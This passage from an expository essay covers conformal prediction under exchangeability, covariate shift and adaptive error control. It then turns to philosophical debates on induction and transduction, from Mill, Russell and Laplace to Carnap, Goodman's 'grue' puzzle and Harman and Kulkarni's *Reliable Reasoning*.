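Assuming independence should therefore help, and Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, works out how much it can help the split method. Suppose someone fixes a threshold in advance, all 99 calibration scores fall below it, and the new example's score with some candidate label falls above it. Under exchangeability, the p-value of that label is 1 per cent, because it could be that exactly one of the hundred examples always scores above the threshold, and that example is equally likely to be in any position. If the draws are independent, the number above the threshold varies and the chance of exactly one is at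 most 37 per cent, so the p-value falls to 0.37 per cent. In this situation, 7 calibration examples are enough to exclude a label at an error rate of 5 per cent, whereas exchangeability alone requires 19.

Every split conformal method therefore has an alternative that is valid for independent draws, never gives a larger p-value and sometimes gives a smaller one. The improvement is limited to a factor of about 2.7 at the very smallest p-values, and Vovk leaves open whether any of these alternatives would be clearly more useful in practice.

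### Leibniz's objection

In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz about his law of large numbers. If he compared pairs of people and found that the younger had outlived the older 1,000 times and the older had outlived the younger 500 times, he would conclude that the younger is twice as likely to live longer. Leibniz replied that things change. "New diseases attack mankind", he wrote, and no number of observed deaths limits what nature may do next.

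The statistician Glenn Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, retells this exchange and thinks Leibniz was right about most real data. The data sets researchers use to compare learning methods fail tests of exchangeability so regularly that shuffling the examples first is standard practice, as Gammerman and Vovk did with their handwritten digits.

Shuffling makes the assumption true in the experiment, but not when the method is later used. Suppose a hospital has ten years of records, and a new disease appeared in the last year. If a researcher shuffles the records and trains on half of them, the training set will contain about half the cases of the new disease, and the method can learn to recognize it. But when the hospital had to diagnose the first patient with the disease, its records contained no earlier cases.

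Conformal prediction can't reliably detect this problem, because it treats every sign of strangeness as evidence against a label. As Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, the method tests, for each candidate label, whether all the examples, including the new one, could be exchangeable, and it keeps the labels that pass. A doctor may suspect that the patient has something new if no label passes, but if one familiar diagnosis happens to pass, she gets a confident and wrong answer.

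Vovk agrees that the assumption of independent draws is highly restrictive. He quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's complaint that nearly all of statistics and machine learning starts from "a bag of exchangeable goodies". Vovk says he is still uncertain whether it makes sense to work out what follows from this assumption first and relax it afterwards, which is the question that matters to him.

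### When the mix of objects changes

According to Shafer, methods such as support vector machines succeed anyway because they depend less on where the objects come from than on a stable relation between object and label. It can be enough that the probability of each label, given the object, stays the same, and that each label is independent of the earlier examples once the object is known. A hospital whose patients are older than they used to be can keep using its old records if the same symptoms at the same age still indicate the same diseases.

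This explains good predictions but not a stated error rate. Suppose a hospital's prediction sets omit the true diagnosis for 2 per cent of patients under 60 and 20 per cent of older patients. If one patient in six is over 60, the overall error rate is 5 per cent. If that share rises to half, the error rate rises to 11 per cent, even though the diseases have not changed.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction for this case. Each calibration example is weighted by the probability of its object in the new population divided by that object's probability in the old one. The p-value of a label is then the total *weight* of the examples at least as strange as the new one, divided by the total weight of all the examples. Both totals include the new example.

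Suppose the hospital calibrated on 50 younger and 10 older patients, and half of its patients are now over 60. Younger patients get a weight of 0.6 and older ones a weight of 3. The new patient is 70, and for some diagnosis one younger and two older calibration patients look at least as strange as he does. The ordinary p-value is 4/61, or 6.6 per cent, so at an error rate of 10 per cent the method would rule this diagnosis out. The weighted p-value is (0.6 + 6 + 3)/63, or 15.2 per cent, so the diagnosis stays in. The drawback of weighting is that no diagnosis for an older patient can now have a p-value below 3/63, or 4.8 per cent. If the hospital started to admit children and had none in its records, a child would get an infinite weight and the method couldn't rule out any diagnosis for that child.

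The correction assumes that the relation between object and label has not changed, and that the weights are known or can be estimated accurately, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out. One can estimate the weights from the unlabelled new objects, which is transductive in that it uses those objects as data. In a 2019 experiment on objects with few measurements each, coverage was still correct with estimated weights. Recent work keeps the condition on the weights, and validity in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (November 2026) still depends on specifying them correctly.

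A similar correction exists for the opposite case, in which the labels become more or less common but the objects with each label look the same as before. During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu but its symptoms don't change. A hospital has to decide which of the two cases applies, and the new patients' symptoms alone may not be enough to tell.

If conditions drift in some unknown way, one can give recent examples more weight. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) limits how far the error rate can rise if the weights are wrong. In its account, every conformal method treats the examples as an unordered collection and relies on an assumed probability that each is the new one. These probabilities are equal under exchangeability and unequal in the weighted methods. If the assumption is wrong, the error rate exceeds ε by at most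 the *total variation distance* between the real and the assumed distribution, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If no event's probability is off by more than 3 percentage points, an intended error rate of 5 per cent can't rise above 8 per cent. Small departures from exchangeability therefore raise the error rate only slightly, but someone still has to judge whether the departure is small.

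### Adjusting ε as errors come in

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data arise. Their method requires the true label after each prediction, and uses it to correct the error rate at which the next prediction set is calculated:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ)

Here ε is the target, εₜ is the current setting, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.005, the value they use, each error lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. The setting can't drift far, because below 0 the prediction set includes every label and the errors stop, while above 1 the set is empty and every prediction is an error. The rises and falls must therefore nearly cancel, which takes about one error for every nine successes.

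If the setting starts at 10 per cent, the share of errors over T predictions differs from the target by at most 0.905/(0.005T). This limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, refitting a standard financial model to about the last five years of prices. They show four stocks for which a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, in the crisis of 2008. With the adaptive setting, coverage over any two years stayed as close to 90 per cent as it would have if the errors had been independent. The method also did well on the other eight stocks.

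A guarantee of long-run coverage can mean very little. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe a way to reach the right coverage without looking at any data. For 90 per cent coverage, the method outputs the set of all possible values nine times, then the empty set once, and repeats. The adaptive method does better only because its underlying scores contain information about the labels.

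Later work therefore studies shorter periods. The first such result required a known amount of change, data from a particular kind of random process and a model that stays fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removed all three conditions. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past predictions as new data arrive. In two simulations with a sudden change and a target of 90 per cent, its coverage was 90.5 and 90.3 per cent. Four methods that do not revise past predictions had coverage of 91.4 to 95.8 per cent, with intervals 19 to 117 per cent wider. Even so, *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that most coverage guarantees still depend on exchangeability.

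### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive forecasting*, which Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer proposed in 2005, also works without assumptions about how outcomes arise. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p of rain every morning. We can treat a statistical test of these forecasts as a gambler who bets at the forecaster's odds and grows rich if the forecasts are bad. Before each forecast, the gambler must say how the stake on rain, S(p), depends on p, and S must be continuous. A negative stake is a bet against rain. The gambler wins S(p)·(1 − p) if it rains and loses S(p)·p if it doesn't. If S(1) is zero or positive, the forecaster announces 1, and the gambler can't gain. If S(0) is zero or negative, the forecaster announces 0, and again the gambler can't gain. Otherwise the stake is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero at some p in between, and the forecaster announces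 that p. The gambler therefore never makes money, whether or not it rains. According to *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, the method gets its name because the forecaster is defending himself against the gambler. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives Takemura's extension to outcomes of many other kinds.

Perdomo and Recht insist that such a guarantee is separate from any belief that the future will resemble the past. In their simplest example, a forecaster predicts each of a basketball player's free throws by repeating the result of the last one. After T throws, the average forecast is within 1/T of the player's success rate. If the player alternates between hits and misses, starting with a hit, and the first forecast is a miss, the averages still agree this closely even though every forecast is wrong. The forecasts pass the chosen test, which compares only averages,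 but would fail a more demanding one.

### Where similarity enters

Shafer's gambler uses a kernel, a function that measures how much a new example resembles each old one. A conformal predictor uses a nonconformity score for the same purpose. Exchangeability does not determine which resemblances matter, so the person who chooses the score has to supply that knowledge.

A score based only on the last few digits of a patient's record number would give correct coverage but useless sets. At an error rate of 5 per cent, about 95 per cent of patients would get a set containing every diagnosis, and the rest would get an empty set.

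Tibshirani and colleagues identify the method that gives the smallest prediction sets on average, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data. It scores an example by the inverse of the probability (or probability density) of its label given its object, so a diagnosis gets a high score if it is rare among patients with the same symptoms. But anyone who knew these probabilities would already have solved the prediction problem. In practice, people estimate them using a model, a distance or a choice of measurements that they believe to be relevant. Shafer thinks choosing what to measure has always been the central question of statistical prediction, and he wonders whether philosophers should count that choice as induction.

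### Green and grue

As long as the examples are exchangeable, the choice of similarity affects only the size of the sets. But whether they are exchangeable can depend on how we describe them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle in 1955 that shows why. An emerald is *grue* if someone examines it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. It is *bleen* if the colours are swapped.

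Suppose we examine nine emeralds before that date and a tenth after it, and all ten are green. The labels are then "green" ten times, which is the same sequence in any order and so is consistent with exchangeability. In the other vocabulary, the labels are "grue" nine times and then "bleen". Exchangeability would make the "bleen" equally likely to come in any of the ten places, but if emeralds are always green, it must come last.

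We can apply full conformal prediction to the tenth emerald before we see its colour. An example's score is the number of other examples with a different label. If we call the tenth emerald green, all ten scores are 0 and the p-value is 1. If we call it blue, it scores 9, each of the others scores 1, and the p-value is 1/10. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the prediction set is {green}. With the labels "grue" and "bleen", the calculation is identical and the set is {grue}, which means blue for an emerald first examined after the date.

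The coverage theorem still holds, because it guarantees that the set will contain the true label at the stated rate only if the labels are exchangeable. Anyone who uses the method has to assume that this is true of either the "green" labels or the "grue" labels. Both assumptions can be true only if the first nine colours behave like tosses of a fair coin, in which case the chance of nine greens in a row would have been 1 in 512.

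Drawing the emeralds from a box in random order doesn't determine which of their properties stays fixed. It makes their colours exchangeable if each stone's colour doesn't depend on when we draw it. But somebody who thinks in terms of "grue" would say that each stone is fixed as grue or bleen, and would accuse us of assuming that it changes on the date.

Including the date in the object and assuming a stable relation between object and label doesn't help either, because "green at every date" and "green before 2030 and blue afterwards" are both stable relations. Under the weighted method, no calibration example comes from after the date, so the new emerald's weight is infinite and the prediction set is {green, blue}, which rules out neither relation. To get a narrower answer, we have to treat emeralds from before and after the date as alike in colour rather than in grueness. An inductive predictor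 makes that choice when it prefers the rule "all emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are grue". The direct route doesn't involve stating either rule, but whoever wrote "green" rather than "grue" in the records has already made the same choice.

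## Can a prediction be justified without accepting a generalisation?

Someone who predicts that the next emerald will be green has to prefer "green" to "grue", but does not obviously have to believe that all emeralds are green. Long before anyone spoke of transduction, philosophers asked whether such predictions depend on a general belief. John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the general statement is never part of the evidence.

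Mill's example was the Duke of Wellington, who was still alive at the time. Logic books would prove the duke mortal with a *syllogism*, an argument that applies a general statement to a case: all men are mortal, the duke is a man, therefore the duke is mortal. But nobody can be certain that all men are mortal while unsure whether the duke is. Mill concluded that we expect the duke to die because John, Thomas and many other people have died. These deaths are all the evidence we have, and generalising from them to "all men are mortal" before we reach the duke adds nothing to it.

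Mill compared a general statement to a note in a notebook. A man who forgets a fact can look it up in his notes, but he didn't learn it from them. In the same way, "all men are mortal" records what people once concluded from particular deaths. Godden (2017), in *Mill on logic*, describes reasoning from particulars to particulars as the only kind that supports conclusions in Mill's system. Mill thought that people constantly reason this way. A child who has burnt his fingers avoids the next candle without forming the maxim that fire burns, and a village woman whose neighbour's child is ill recommends whatever cured her own.

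In "On Our Knowledge of General Principles", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell argued that we should infer that Socrates is mortal directly from the men who have died, without first concluding that all men are mortal. If all men are mortal, so is Socrates, but Socrates could be mortal even if some other man were not. The same evidence therefore makes Socrates' mortality more probable than the generalisation, and reasoning through the generalisation gives us less confidence in the conclusion than the evidence warrants. Russell applied this only to generalisations from experience. In arithmetic he thought it right to start from the general statement, because counting more pairs doesn't make us surer that two and two are four.

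### Ten successes in a row

The *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, puts numbers on Russell's argument. Suppose a new treatment has worked for all of its first ten patients, and that beforehand we considered every long-run success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally probable. Laplace's rule says that after s successes in n trials, the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the eleventh patient this is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. If the treatment works again, the probability for the twelfth patient is 12/13, and so on. The probability that it works for all of the next thousand patients is

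11/12 × 12/13 × … × 1010/1011 = 11/1011

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. This is about 1 per cent. The prediction for the next patient is well supported, but the law that the treatment always works is not, even if "always" covers only a thousand more people.

The calculation also shows an ambiguity in Mill's argument. He held that evidence good enough for one new case is good enough for the general statement, since nothing in the evidence singles out that case. Each of the next thousand patients has the same 92 per cent chance of recovery, but the expected number of recoveries is only 917, so we shouldn't expect all of them to recover.

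The figure of 1 per cent depends heavily on Laplace's prior, which assigns zero probability to a success rate of exactly 100 per cent. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that with such a prior no general law could become probable, and proposed giving laws a positive probability from the start. If we give "the treatment always works" a prior probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over all success rates, then ten successes raise the law's probability to 11/12 and the probability that the next patient recovers to 143/144. As Russell said, the prediction is still more probable than the law, but now both are well supported.

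The calculation also doesn't show that predicting through a rule is less accurate. A clinic that adopts the rule "predict recovery for everyone" makes the same predictions as one that reasons afresh from the ten cases each time. Under Laplace's prior, both should expect about 83 errors in the next thousand predictions. The first clinic can use its rule without believing that it is right about every patient. It loses confidence in the way Russell described only if it takes the probability of the law as the probability of each prediction. The correct calculation is

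P(next patient recovers) = P(law) + P(law is false) × P(next patient recovers, given that the law is false)

If the law is that the next thousand patients will all recover, the first term is 1 per cent and the second is 91 per cent. Russell's roundabout route leaves out the second term.

A weaker generalisation can be more probable than the prediction. Under Laplace's prior, ten successes make it 96 per cent probable that the treatment works at least three-quarters of the time. Russell's argument doesn't apply here because this generalisation doesn't imply that any particular patient will recover.

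People sometimes have good reason to use a rule they know is false. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in their review of Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's book *Reliable Reasoning*, quote Vapnik's advice that when observations are few, we often have to fit a polynomial of lower degree than the true one, even if we know the true degree. The simpler curve has the wrong shape, but it can predict better than a badly estimated curve of the right shape. They point out that a method designed to predict in this way can't be relied on to find true theories.

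### Johnson and Carnap

Laplace's calculation doesn't seem to go directly from case to case, because it assumes that the treatment has some unknown success rate. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson did without that assumption. In the third volume of his *Logic*, Johnson (1924) called inference from observed instances to a new one *eduction*, and derived its probabilities from two assumptions about the instances themselves. The first, now known as exchangeability, is that all orderings of the same results are equally probable. The second is that every possible total of successes is equally probable.

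With ten patients there are eleven possible totals, from 0 to 10, so the probability of ten successes is 1/11. With eleven patients there are twelve totals, so the probability of eleven successes is 1/12. The probability of an eleventh success after ten is therefore 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12. This matches Laplace's answer, but the calculation doesn't use a success rate.

Conformal prediction keeps Johnson's first assumption and drops the second. As a result, it guarantees only that, before anyone was treated, the chance of ten successes followed by a failure was at most 1 in 11. It doesn't give the probability that the eleventh patient will recover after ten successes.

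In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a system of inductive logic. He considered *predictive inference*, from one sample to another, the most important kind of inductive inference, and thought philosophers had overestimated the role of universal laws. In his system, a law such as "all swans are white" has probability zero in an infinite population, however many white swans we have seen. But if we have seen ten swans and all were white, the probability that the next swan is white is 11/12. Carnap called this probability the law's *qualified-instance confirmation* and used it to measure how far we can rely on the law. He argued that an engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold for the bridge she is building, not throughout the universe.

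Karl Popper objected that Carnap's qualified-instance confirmation hardly changes when a law is refuted. If we see 999 white swans and one black one, "all swans are white" is false, but its qualified-instance confirmation is still 1,000/1,002, or 99.8 per cent. That is an absurd degree of belief in the law, though a sensible degree of belief that the next swan will be white. Carnap's number measures support for a prediction, so we can't also use it to decide whether to believe the law.

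Carnap's work also shows that reasoning from case to case requires an assumption about how the cases are connected. Giving every complete description of the world the same probability makes it impossible to learn from experience, though it may seem the most neutral starting point. Even after a hundred successes in a hundred trials, the next trial succeeds with probability one half, because each description in which it succeeds has an equally probable counterpart in which it fails. Carnap made learning possible by instead giving the same probability to every possible set of totals for successes and failures, as Johnson had done.

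The results then depend on which properties the language includes. Suppose the only earlier patient had a fever and appendicitis, and a new patient has a fever. If fever and appendicitis are the only properties in the language, the earlier case raises the probability that the new patient has appendicitis from 1/2 to 2/3. If the language also has a word for left-handedness, the probability rises only to 3/5, even though nobody has recorded whether either patient is left-handed.

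### Harman's objection

In two papers of the 1960s, Harman argued that induction from observed instances is *inference to the best explanation*. Suppose a clinic's records show ten treated patients, all of whom recovered. We then learn that the clinic deletes the records of patients who die. The ten recoveries no longer give us reason to expect the next patient to recover, because the deletions explain why we see only recoveries. On Harman's view, the records support the prediction only if the best explanation for them is something like "this treatment generally works". A doctor who makes the prediction therefore accepts that generalisation, even if she never states it.

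A defender of Mill can reply that the deletions are just another particular fact. The clinic selected the ten recorded patients because they recovered, but it did not select the new patient that way, so the eleven cases are not exchangeable. Exchangeability concerns only these eleven people and implies nothing about whether the treatment works. But if we ask the doctor why she thinks the new patient is comparable with the others, she will probably mention general facts, for example that the clinic keeps every record and hasn't changed the treatment. Harman's objection therefore shows that the prediction needs some background belief about how the cases came about, but not that the doctor must first conclude that the treatment generally works.

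In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Harman and Kulkarni proposed, as a compromise, that a transductive predictor accepts a partial generalisation whose content depends on which new cases have come up. In the nine-example problem, 1 to 4 are labelled A and 8 to 12 are labelled B. If the new object is 5 and the predictor labels it A, she accepts what all the cut-offs between 5 and 8 have in common, which is that objects up to 5 are A and objects from 8 upwards are B. She takes no position on 6 or 7. If the new object had been 7 and she had labelled it B, she would have taken no position on 5 or 6.

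The compromise also answers Russell's argument in this example. If every cut-off is equally probable beforehand, the probability that 5 is an A is 75 per cent, while any exact cut-off has a probability of zero. The partial generalisation also has a probability of 75 per cent, because for cut-off rules it is true exactly when 5 is an A. The predictor therefore loses no confidence by accepting it, but she has to assume that some cut-off rule is correct.

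Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, suggest two applications outside machine learning. The first is to psychological experiments that seem to show that people are inconsistent. If someone classifies the same case differently on two occasions, no single rule fits both answers. But a person who reasons transductively may do this when the other cases to be judged are different, as the widest-gap method did with the number 5. Some apparent inconsistency could therefore be reasonable, but this would not justify changing an answer when all the labelled and unlabelled cases are the same. One could test the idea by giving people the same labelled examples with different sets of unlabelled ones.

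The second application is to *moral particularism*, the view that a person can judge particular acts right or wrong without relying on general moral principles. Suppose someone is confident in her judgements of several past acts and now has to judge three new ones. On a transductive account, she could look for verdicts that make sense of the old and new acts together. She would accept something general, but only as much as these cases required, and she could leave open what she would say about other acts.

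### The symposium of 2009

In a symposium on *Reliable Reasoning* in the philosophy journal *Abstracta*, Thagard (2009) argued in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices* that only one of the two supposedly new features of transduction was new. This was the use of information about which new cases have come up. He knew of no psychological theory of concept learning that included it, and no experiment showing that people can do it. He argued that going from case to case without a rule was not new, citing, besides Mill and Russell, research on analogy and the *exemplar* theory of concepts, on which a person's concept of a dog is a collection of remembered dogs rather than a general description.

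Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, doubted that these examples avoid using rules. Classifying an animal by recalling the most similar one, for instance, is a nearest-neighbour method and so contains a hidden rule.

Shafer considered the on-line setting, where the predictor can work out a new rule after each true label arrives and apply it to a single object. He asked whether a rule used for one prediction and then discarded is really a rule, and whether finding it counts as induction. Harman and Kulkarni replied that he and Thagard were both using "transduction" differently from Vapnik. In Vapnik's sense, the predictor is told which new cases need labels, but not what their true labels are.

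One answer to Shafer's question is that a predictor can use a rule without accepting it as a generalisation. Someone who works out a rule, uses it to label one patient and then discards it has relied only on its label for that patient. She would work out a new rule for anyone else, so she has no reason to defend the labels the first rule would give other patients.

Someone can use the same rule for everybody without believing it. In Laplace's example, the clinic can be 92 per cent confident of each of its next thousand predictions and 99 per cent confident that at least one is wrong. The philosopher David Makinson described a similar case in 1965, now known as the *preface paradox*, in which an author believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. A method's hidden rule combines all the predictions the method would make, and a person can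 have good reason to trust each prediction while doubting that all of them are right.

Harman and Kulkarni come close to Mill's view in their reply to Michael Strevens. They say that the training data and the features of the new case together support its classification, even when the method uses a rule to get from one to the other. They think an inductive method is justified by its reliability. Someone who trusts a prediction for this reason doesn't need to believe that all men are mortal, but does need to believe another generalisation, that the method is usually right.

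Harman and Kulkarni justify relying on enumerative induction, their name for empirical risk minimization, with the theorem that it is reliable when the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, proved that no general procedure can determine, for every class described by a formula of arithmetic, whether its VC dimension is finite. Zhao grants that we can usually tell for a particular class, so the result seldom prevents anyone from using the theorem.

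### What a stated rule is good for

Thagard objected to judging methods only by their reliability, mainly because people also want to understand why things happen. We can tell that a staggering man is probably drunk by remembering other drunken people. But explaining why he staggers requires a generalisation, such as that alcohol impairs muscle control. Scientists have also gone beyond classification to infer the existence of things they couldn't observe directly, including genes and viruses. Such inferences are often wrong, as with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. But Thagard argued that we would have no antiviral drugs without them.

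Harman and Kulkarni reply that experts can supply labels for things we can't observe, such as a person's mental state. They add that a preference for rules that provide understanding can influence the choice of hypothesis class. Expert labels would not have helped anyone discover the first virus, however, because nobody could have labelled examples with a concept that didn't yet exist. Harman and Kulkarni accept that statistical learning theory is only one part of a theory of inductive reasoning.

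A general rule doesn't necessarily provide understanding either. "A below 6, B from 6 upwards" covers every number but explains nothing. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine stains on clothes. It may be accurate as long as smoking causes both. If the government then started washing everyone's clothes, the rule would wrongly predict that cancer would become rarer. Comparing people directly with similar people in the records would lead to the same mistake. Predicting the effect of the washing requires knowing what causes the cancer, which neither ordinary inductive methods nor transductive ones are designed to find out.

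A stated rule is more clearly useful for criticising a prediction. Mill thought general statements add nothing to the evidence, but valued them as a check on it. A Roman who admired the emperor Marcus Aurelius and his predecessor might have expected the next emperor, Commodus, to rule justly too. If he had asked whether the same evidence showed that all Roman emperors were just, he would have remembered Nero and Domitian. He already knew about them, but he might not have thought of them while considering only Commodus.

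A direct method's prediction can be open to some criticism if the method reports which old cases influenced it. A doctor who learns that the program compared a young athlete with an eighty-year-old diabetic can object to the comparison, but to do so she needs some view about which similarities matter. Shafer raises this problem for a juror who hears opposing lawyers compare the case with quite different series of earlier cases. He thinks that philosophy and theories of subjective probability offer some guidance on how the juror should choose between them, but that machine learning does not.

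A skill can also be hard to pass on without a rule. Mill tells of a Scottish manufacturer who hired an English dyer, famous for his colours, to teach the other workers. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful and could not convert this into weights, so he was unable to teach anyone. A computer program avoids this problem, since anyone can copy it together with its training set.

Stating rules has disadvantages too. Mill warned that people forget the cases behind a maxim and go on believing it even after they have learned to avoid the mistake that led to it. Someone who returns to the original cases for every prediction can use a corrected record immediately. A rule stated afterwards may also misrepresent how a decision was made. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, advised a colonial governor with no legal training to announce his verdicts boldly but never give reasons, because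 the verdicts would probably be right and the reasons would almost certainly be wrong. Mill agreed that the governor might judge well from experience alone, but thought an equally experienced man who had also learned sound general principles would judge better.

Consistency between batches matters most when a prediction determines how someone is treated. Suppose two people with identical records apply for a benefit in different months. A transductive method may accept one and reject the other only because different people applied alongside them. Even if using the other applications makes the method more accurate on average, the rejected applicant has a reasonable complaint, because nothing in her own record explains the difference. An agency could prevent this by fixing one rule in advance, though it might then make more errors. By contrast, nobody has reason to object if a post office program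 reads the same stroke as a 1 in one person's handwriting and as a 7 in another's.

People who want only a prediction may not need an explanation. Harman and Kulkarni leave open when it is worth looking for underlying principles and when good predictions are enough. The answer depends largely on how the prediction will be used. A farmer who wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow can't change the weather and will find out within a day whether the forecast was right. A doctor considering a treatment that none of her patients has received needs some idea of how it works, because her records contain no cases from which to predict its effect.
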